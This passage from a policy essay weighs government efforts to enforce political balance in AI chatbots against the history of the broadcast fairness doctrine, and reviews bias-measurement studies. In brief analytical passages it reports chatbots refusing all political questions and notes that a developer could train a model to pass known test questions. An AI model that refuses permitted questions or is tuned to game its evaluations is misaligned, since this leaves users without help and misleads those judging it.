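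Even then, the audit would raise a compelled-speech problem. In *Zauderer* (1985) the Supreme Court let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it refused to apply that lenient rule to a notice about abortion that California required some pregnancy centres to post. An audit law would go beyond requiring disclosure of facts, such as the source of a model's training data, because the company would have to commission a judgment about whether its own model treats conservatives unfairly.

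Two disputes over California laws suggest which disclosure requirements courts may allow. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. But in March 2026, in a challenge by xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, a federal judge refused to block a law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. Bahrad Sokhansanj and Mackenzie Arnold, in a Lawfare article that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote, similarly think that laws requiring facts about training data are easier to defend than laws requiring assessments of possible bias. Blackburn's audits would require such assessments. If a bad audit result also led to a penalty, the law would be regulating the chatbot's answers themselves, and *Moody* would be a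 further obstacle.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC had already used it against AI companies that made false claims about their products, such as that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that goes much further, under which a company could break the law by building an undisclosed "ideological objective" into its AI system. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0. Trump had ordered a statement on deception and state AI laws in December 2025.

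The FTC bases its argument on how companies market their chatbots. OpenAI writes that it is working to make its systems "more useful and reliable", Anthropic describes its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI sells Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". From statements like these, and from the sale of chatbots as tools for solving problems, the FTC infers a promise that the system aims to give the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources. It argues that consumers reasonably believe this promise, so if a company secretly trains the system towards some other goal, consumers are mistaken about what they are using.

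A Section 5 case requires more than a mistaken belief. *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), from the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, lists three elements: a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead; a consumer acting reasonably; and an effect on the consumer's choices. The FTC thinks hidden steering meets the third element because people may act on worse advice or pay for a service that does not behave as advertised.

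Suppose a user asks a chatbot to compare two parties' tax plans, and the developer has secretly trained it to make one plan look cheaper. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the user, even if it made no money from the slant. The FTC would generally not object if the chatbot simply got a figure wrong. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the FTC treats such "hallucinations" as a limit of the technology.

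The FTC's examples are less even-handed than that one. They include training a model to correct what its developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts, and putting "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. Another is changing outputs to avoid liability under Colorado's AI law, which can hold AI companies responsible for discriminatory results when customers use their systems. The FTC argues that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the state law requires companies to deceive people. According to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*, the footnotes mention Anthropic more than half a dozen times, often as an example of bias, but do not mention Elon Musk's publicly acknowledged interventions in Grok's answers.

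A company could avoid liability by telling users, clearly and prominently, that its system puts certain aims ahead of what they would otherwise expect. Disclosing this only in the terms of service would not be enough, and the more surprising the aim, the more prominent the notice would have to be.

The FTC took comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July 31. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, as the law firm BCLP (2026) notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, so even after issuing a final version, the FTC would still have to bring a case and prove deception.

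### What the comments argued

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the agency to adopt the policy "in full". The group argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral truths, and that a reasonable consumer would not expect this from a product advertised as useful and reliable.

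This argument has some force when the steering is deliberate and secret. If a company advertised a chatbot as impartial but secretly instructed it to favour one candidate, its customers would have a fair complaint. The FTC could prove the case from the company's own documents, without deciding which candidate deserved support.

But the FTC's proposal also covers other cases, and much of the criticism was about the promise it says companies have made. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF pointed out that "truth-seeking" and "safe" are different promises, and that customers choose between products partly on that basis. Szóka and colleagues argued that phrases like "useful and reliable" are puffery, sales talk too vague to prove false, which the FTC generally does not pursue under its 1983 policy on deception. They also criticised the evidence about consumers. The FTC cited an Anthropic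 finding that only 8.7 per cent of users check the facts that matter in their conversations, and concluded that people trust the system's aims, but users who don't check may just be busy.

Others, including the law firm ZwillGen (2026) in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting*, objected that a model has no neutral state for developers to depart from. Developers have to make choices in post-training to get a usable chatbot, so the FTC cannot simply tell them to stop interfering. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added in a public comment that large groups of Americans want different answers on guns or immigration, and no chatbot can meet all their expectations. They also asked how the FTC would distinguish a political agenda from an honest mistake.

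Purnell and Thierer (2026) write in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* that enforcement would require officials to compare a company's declared ideology with its model's outputs and decide whether they match. They agree with the FTC that state AI laws are a problem, but they think this remedy would have the government judging political speech.

The constitutional objection specific to the FTC's proposal is that it singles out one side's ideas. The FTC named equity and historical injustice as distortions, which Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call viewpoint discrimination. They warn that a later FTC could use the same theory against chatbots' answers on climate science or vaccines. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) also calls the proposal jawboning, because its key terms are undefined and a company that changes its model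 as a precaution may never get a decision it can challenge in court.

Some commenters wanted changes rather than withdrawal. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, wrote that companies must not falsify facts in the name of fairness, but asked the FTC to protect companies' efforts to prevent discrimination. They had reason to ask, since Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the FTC's theory could cover companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

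### "Fair and Balanced"

The FTC had faced a similar request in July 2004, when the liberal group MoveOn.org and Common Cause complained that Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive advertising. They said the network deliberately distorted its reports to promote the Republican Party, and they asked the FTC to make it stop using the slogan, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *FTC petition challenges Fox slogan*.

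The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, rejected the petition the same day. He saw "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news", and said the First Amendment did not leave that task to his agency (reported in NextTV's *FTC Won't Investigate Fox Slogan*). In 2020 another Republican chairman, Joe Simons, gave much the same answer when Republican lawmakers wanted action against social media companies.

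Fox's slogan promised political balance more explicitly than the marketing lines the FTC quotes from AI companies, so the 2004 refusal is an awkward precedent for the agency. The FTC could reply that it is now looking for hidden aims in a product's design, and that training documents can reveal them. Without such documents, though, it would have to infer those aims from the chatbot's answers, which is the kind of inquiry Muris refused to make.

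### Problems with the disclosure remedy

A disclosure requirement would make a company tell its customers, in effect, that its chatbot is not designed to give the best answer, even though the company may well believe that its choices make the answers better. Szóka and colleagues argue that the notice would therefore be a contested opinion about the company's own product, and *Zauderer* covers only uncontroversial facts. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected a similar requirement, under which manufacturers had to state that their products had not been found "conflict free" if they could not rule out that minerals in them had financed armed groups in and around Congo.

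Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive a legal challenge, because the text already exists and the company would not have to characterise it. Publication would expose an instruction to promote a candidate, but not a leaning the model picked up in post-training.

The FTC's concession about disclosure also weakens its claim to override Colorado's law, as Sayyed (2026) points out in a separate comment on TechFreedom's site. If a notice can prevent deception, a company can comply with both state and federal law by obeying Colorado's law and telling its customers that it does.

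The federal contract clause would require vendors to commit to neutrality, which could have given the FTC a more explicit promise to enforce. But Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC could not base a deception case on a statement the government had required.

### How the measures compare with the fairness doctrine

| Measure | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Add views or remove a slant? | Who judges | Penalty |
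|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness doctrine | Licensed broadcasters | Holding a licence; airing one side of a controversial public issue | Add opposing views | The FCC, with deference to the station, then the courts | Usually an order to air more; at worst, loss of the licence |
| Executive Order 14319 | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | A federal contract | Remove the slant or disclose it | The agency that buys the model | Loss of the contract and removal costs |
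| Missouri's letters | Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | A ranking that the attorney general disputed | Remove the slant | The attorney general, then a court if he sues | None directly; threat of a lawsuit |
| Blackburn's draft bill | Companies with high-risk AI systems | A yearly deadline | Look for a slant | Outside auditors | None in force, because the bill is not law |
| FTC proposal | Companies marketing AI systems | Undisclosed steering away from what users expect | Remove the slant or disclose it | The FTC, then the courts | None from the statement itself; a Section 5 case could follow |

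The largest difference is what the speaker must do. Under the fairness doctrine, a station had to add the missing view, but it did not have to tone down a partisan host or announce a bias. None of the four newer measures expressly requires a chatbot to present opposing views, although a company might include such views to show neutrality.

The fairness doctrine was also more even-handed as written. The FCC did not publish a list of ideas it considered distortions, whereas Trump's order and the FTC's examples mostly identify ideas associated with the left. In this respect, the newer measures are harder to defend than the doctrine was.

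Few people in these disputes have invoked the doctrine by name. The clearest comparison comes from Szóka and colleagues, who end their comments to the FTC with Reagan's 1987 veto of the bill to make it law. They write that conservatives have long understood the danger of government control of media in the name of "fairness", and that what was true of broadcasters is true of AI services. (They put the veto after the FCC's repeal, but it came first.)

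Other critics chose different comparisons. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagined the FTC's policy applied to newspapers, Inserra and colleagues used Fox's slogan and the *New York Times* motto, and Purnell and Thierer used video games. Thierer has often compared neutrality rules for social media with the fairness doctrine, but he and Purnell did not mention it in their comment on chatbots. Supporters of the newer measures also seem to avoid the doctrine: Burtell and Mahmood argue for transparency, and America First Legal relies on consumer protection.

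## Could political balance be defined and enforced in a chatbot?

The FCC's enforcement of political balance in broadcasting is a precedent for enforcing it in chatbots. The FCC seldom punished a station, but many broadcasters said they avoided controversial subjects because of the fairness doctrine, and officials under two presidents used the doctrine against their critics.

### How complaints fared

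The FCC relied on complaints rather than monitoring stations itself. According to Rowan's *Broadcast Fairness* (1984), the FCC logged 10,301 fairness matters in fiscal year 1980. It asked the broadcaster to respond in 28 of them and ruled against the station in six, each time with an admonition. Written complaints had slightly better odds than this, because 80 to 90 per cent of the "complaints" were phone calls. But staff filed about half the letters without replying, and answered about half the rest with a five-page form explaining what a complaint had to contain. Most people who got the form never wrote back.

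When a complaint did succeed, the parties usually negotiated a remedy. In spring 1980 KKHI, a San Francisco radio station, aired 135 advertisements for a ballot measure on rent control and apparently nothing against it. After the FCC wrote to the station twice, KKHI gave the measure's opponents 42 free spots, and the FCC accepted this.

According to Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control*, the only station to lose its licence under the fairness doctrine was WXUR, run near Philadelphia by the conservative preacher Carl McIntire. The appeals court relied on a different ground, that the owners had misrepresented their plans. People who knew the case disagreed about whether the station had been unbalanced. Rowan writes that it "blatantly excluded opposing views", while the FCC's hearing examiner found it almost inconceivable that any station could have aired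 more varied opinions. The commissioners overruled him, partly because WXUR's hosts had been hostile to guests who disagreed with them.

### Did the doctrine discourage coverage?

In its *Fairness Report* (1985), the FCC argued that the doctrine did harm even when stations won their cases. KREM-TV in Spokane spent 20 months and at least $20,000 in legal fees clearing itself of a complaint about its coverage of a bond issue. The city's three television stations together reported yearly profits of about $494,000 at the time. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending a documentary on abuses in private pensions.

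Some stations said they had dropped programmes to avoid such costs. A radio station in Southern California cancelled a series on religious cults, and a station owned by Meredith turned down a paid programme on the nuclear arms race. These broadcasters wanted the doctrine gone, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The FCC's leaders had also turned against the doctrine, whereas in 1974 the agency had seen no credible evidence of a chilling effect.

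The most convincing evidence came from a group that wanted to keep the doctrine. The Public Media Center, which helped activists use it, described a California campaign for a bottle deposit. The campaigners wrote to all 500 stations in the state, urging them not to sell airtime to the beverage industry and asking for free time to answer any industry advertisements they ran. Fewer than a third of the stations sold the industry airtime.

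The doctrine's defenders replied that few stations ever had to answer a complaint, and that some of the broadcasters had misread the rules. The FCC answered that a programme is still lost when a station drops it because of a misread rule. That seems right, but it does not show how much coverage the doctrine prevented overall, or whether it prompted more than it prevented.

The doctrine's defenders had a stronger argument about groups that stations had shut out. An anti-nuclear group with a good lawyer got free spots within days from every station that had carried the industry's advertisements. In Jackson, Mississippi, the television station WLBT refused to air views favouring integration and sometimes cut off network reports on civil rights. The United Church of Christ and others challenged its licence in 1964, on grounds that included racial discrimination and one-sided coverage. The FCC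 repeatedly let WLBT stay on the air, and a federal appeals court eventually ordered the commission to take away the station's licence.

### Complaints as a political weapon

When conservative broadcasters attacked President Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty, a committee set up and funded by Democrats demanded free reply time whenever a station aired such an attack (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998, *"Chilling" the Internet?*). The party extended the tactic to the 1964 election, and 1,035 letters to stations won it 1,678 hours of free airtime. William Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later admitted that the aim was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue (quoted in Reason's *Trump's Vision of Broadcast Regulation Is a Threat to Conservatives*).

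President Nixon's aide Charles Colson visited the three television networks in September 1970 and then phoned CBS executives about once a month. In 1973 CBS stopped airing analysis immediately after presidential speeches. Its chairman denied that the White House had influenced him, and CBS resumed the practice some months later. According to the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, Colson's plan also led to the complaint about NBC's pensions documentary.

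Some of this pressure did not depend on the fairness doctrine. Nixon's allies also challenged the licences of the *Washington Post*'s television stations in Florida, which they could have done without the doctrine. Its defenders argued in 1985 that politicians would always find other ways to pressure broadcasters. The FCC replied that this was no reason to keep a rule that gave politicians a way to do so.

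### Radio after the doctrine

If the doctrine had discouraged discussion of public affairs, such discussion should have increased after it ended in 1987. Hazlett and Sosa counted radio formats from 1975 to 1995. News, talk and public affairs formats made up 4.3 per cent of AM radio in 1975, about 6.7 per cent in 1987 and 27.6 per cent in 1995. They take this as powerful evidence of a chilling effect.

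The doctrine's repeal probably explains only part of the rise in informational programming on AM radio. The doctrine had covered FM stations too, but the informational share on FM rose only from 4.6 to 7.4 per cent over the 20 years. The number of FM stations doubled in that time, and FM has better sound, so AM stations that were losing music listeners had a strong reason to switch to talk. Hazlett and Sosa acknowledge AM's advantage in talk and argue that repeal freed stations to use it. The format data do not show how much of the rise came from each cause.

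The data also don't measure balance. A 2007 report by the liberal Center for American Progress, described by Pew Research Center, found that 91 per cent of weekday talk programming at the five largest station owners was conservative. So political talk on the radio grew considerably after repeal, and much of it was conservative.

### Which views have to be included?

The FCC required stations to air "major" or "significant" views, not every view, so officials had to review decisions about which views were significant. Law professor Eugene Volokh discusses this problem in *"Viewpoint Diversity" Requirements as a New Fairness Doctrine* (2025), which is about conditions on government funding for universities rather than AI.

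Volokh distinguishes rules that require viewpoint neutrality from rules that require viewpoint diversity. The equal-time rule is neutral because it treats candidates alike whatever they believe. The fairness doctrine required diversity, so someone had to choose which views to include. He argues that the doctrine necessarily protected mainstream opinions over fringe ones, discouraged unorthodox speech, and made it easier for officials to pressure broadcasters. By contrast, a contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog defends the FCC's current leadership, arguing that the agency is promoting a variety of viewpoints rather than suppressing any.

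Volokh's argument applies fairly directly to chatbots. Some people want to raise the minimum wage, for example, while others want to freeze it, abolish it, vary it by region or replace it with wage subsidies. A rule that required "both sides" would probably cover the first two and let the company decide whether to include the others.

### What is different about a chatbot

The FCC judged a station's programming as a whole, and anyone with a radio could hear it. A chatbot's conversations are private, so a regulator could review its output as a whole only by reading what people had asked. A user could send in a screenshot, but the company could answer that the user had steered the conversation or that other people get different answers. Campaigners could also prompt a chatbot until it said something damaging, so complaints would be even easier to organise than they were in 1964.

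In another way, chatbots are easier to check than broadcasters. FCC staff used tapes and stopwatches to time how long a station had given each side. A regulator can ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times, and about 400 answers are enough to estimate, to within roughly five percentage points, how often it leaves out one side. But the estimate holds only for that wording, model version and set of operator instructions, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to do well on them.

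Refusals are another difficulty. The fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues, so a chatbot that declined all political questions would break an equivalent rule. But many people now see refusing as a way to stay neutral. When researchers at the Brookings Institution gave political quizzes to chatbots in late 2025, Google's Gemini refused every question and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused many. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* treats these refusals as safeguards. A law that punished only slanted answers would encourage chatbots to refuse, much as some stations found it safest to sell no political advertising.

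### How researchers measure slant

The Brookings researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini, Grok and two chatbots built for conservatives, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. They used the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from Pew. They asked each question three times in new conversations, pressed a chatbot up to five times if it declined to answer, and scored its most frequent answer.

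Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered scored left of centre. Arya was the most conservative on both quizzes, but its answers to 42.5 per cent of the questions varied between attempts. Truth Search cited conservative outlets but also scored left of centre. The researchers call such quizzes an imperfect measure, and few people ask a chatbot how strongly it agrees with a statement about globalisation.

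*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* test closer to ordinary use. The *Post* put questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford to six models and classified the arguments in their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one, according to a summary on the news site AInauten. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of cases. The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which may have exaggerated the slant by leaving little room for a second side, but the limit does not fully explain the slant, since Gemini usually included both sides.

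In a third study, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure covers more than bias, since nearly 36 per cent of those answers contained a factual error. Accuracy and slant need separate scores because an answer can be wrong without favouring anyone. It can also mislead with true statements, for instance by leaving out inconvenient facts. In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) consider this kind of bias inherently hard to detect.

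The three tests produced different results for Grok. In the Brookings study, it had moved to the right on one quiz but was an "establishment liberal" on the other. In the *Post*'s test, it leaned left more often than not. In Forum AI's study, its biased answers mostly favoured the right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The researchers tested different versions with different questions, so all three results may be correct. But a regulator could accuse Grok of either bias, depending on which test the regulator used.

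### What the companies promise and measure

AI companies have adopted their own neutrality policies. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default". In September 2026, a conservative watchdog published a ChatGPT answer that ranked Trump among the greatest threats to democracy. OpenAI responded by repeating its statement and said that such an answer "shouldn't happen" (Pariseau (2026), in *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler*). Anthropic says it wants Claude to be even-handed and to favour no ideology.

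Each company also tests its models. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and has a model grade the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. In October 2025 it estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. That figure counts all of ChatGPT's answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. The Brookings researchers also complain that OpenAI has not published enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.

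Anthropic's test gives a model paired prompts that request the same thing from opposing sides, such as an essay defending each party's health policy, and an AI grader compares the two responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models about 95, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. The main grader was a Claude model, an obvious weakness, although Anthropic released the test so others could check it. The company also conceded that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

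A company can end a voluntary policy whenever it wants. In July 2025, Grok's response to a user named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version gave the answer "sub-replacement fertility rates".

### A definition based on approval

The most precise definition of neutrality comes from Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that a chatbot asked about a controversial topic should give an answer that meets two conditions:

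1. As many people as possible from each side would say that it "fairly includes their perspective".
2. The same percentage of each side says so.

Stray calls this "maximum equal approval". The people surveyed say whether the answer represents their view fairly alongside the others. They don't have to agree with it or like it best. Since nobody can run a survey for every question, he suggests training a model to predict the results.

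He rejects the simpler idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but the model might do this by hiding good arguments or lying.

The two conditions select the answer with the highest approval among those that equal shares of the two sides approve of. But Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which could mean making the smaller of the two shares as large as possible. Suppose 70 per cent of one side and 60 per cent of the other approve of one answer, while 40 per cent of each approve of another. Requiring equal approval selects the second answer, even though fewer people on each side approve of it. Maximising the smaller share selects the first, which seems more sensible.

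Stray's definition also needs a list of sides. He would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he thinks it may be practical to survey only three to five groups. Choosing them is the problem Volokh identified, and Stray says it may be the hardest part of his proposal.

### One question under three standards

Whether a chatbot counts as politically balanced can depend on the standard used. In the table below, a user asks three imaginary chatbots whether Congress should raise the minimum wage, and a tester then asks each for two persuasive essays. All the figures are invented.

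| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the user | 200 words for a rise, 80 against | 140 words for, 140 against | Declines |
| Essay for a rise | 600 words | 600 words | Declines |
| Essay against a rise | 600 words, equally good | 250 words, opening with a warning | Declines |
| Contrasting views | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Equal space | Fail | Pass | Pass, at zero words each |
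| Even-handedness on paired prompts | Pass | Fail | Pass, unless the test penalises refusals |

The fairness doctrine never required equal time, so Chatbot A would probably satisfy it as long as its 80 words stated the opposing case reasonably. Chatbot B passes a word-count test but gives worse help to people who oppose a rise. Chatbot C treats all users equally, but only because it doesn't help any of them.

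Each standard also has gaps. Equal space is easy to check, but a chatbot could fill one side's 140 words with its weakest arguments. Paired prompts would expose that in the essays, but they reveal little about how the chatbot answers a plain question. An auditor under Blackburn's bill, or the FTC in a deception case, would have to pick a standard or combine several, and the choice would partly determine which companies were found at fault.

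### False balance

All three standards can go wrong on questions that have a correct answer. Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, but many Republicans have told pollsters that his win was not legitimate. A chatbot that gave equal space to both claims would mislead its users. In a paired test, the tester would have to decide whether an essay arguing that Trump won is comparable to one arguing that Biden won. If the tester treats the two as comparable, a chatbot would lose points for accurately correcting only the first.

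Maximum equal approval has the same weakness. In a hypothetical case, 95 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans approve of an answer that states the result and explains why the fraud claims failed in court, while 45 per cent of each party approve of a vaguer answer that calls the result disputed. The vaguer answer would win, even under the looser version of the definition.

Stray thinks a chatbot need not hedge for most people on a fact as well established as the earth being round. For a user who believes the earth is flat, he thinks it should include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the evidence for a round earth will prove more convincing. This is reasonable for a belief with few followers. When millions of voters hold a false belief, they count as a side under his test, and he would rather let the belief "fail on the merits" than exclude it. A chatbot could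 do that by describing the fraud claims accurately and then saying that they are false, but people who believe the claims may not call that fair.

A regulator could avoid false balance by checking accuracy first and applying a balance test only to questions that remain open. It would then need an official list of settled questions, and a new administration could change the list.
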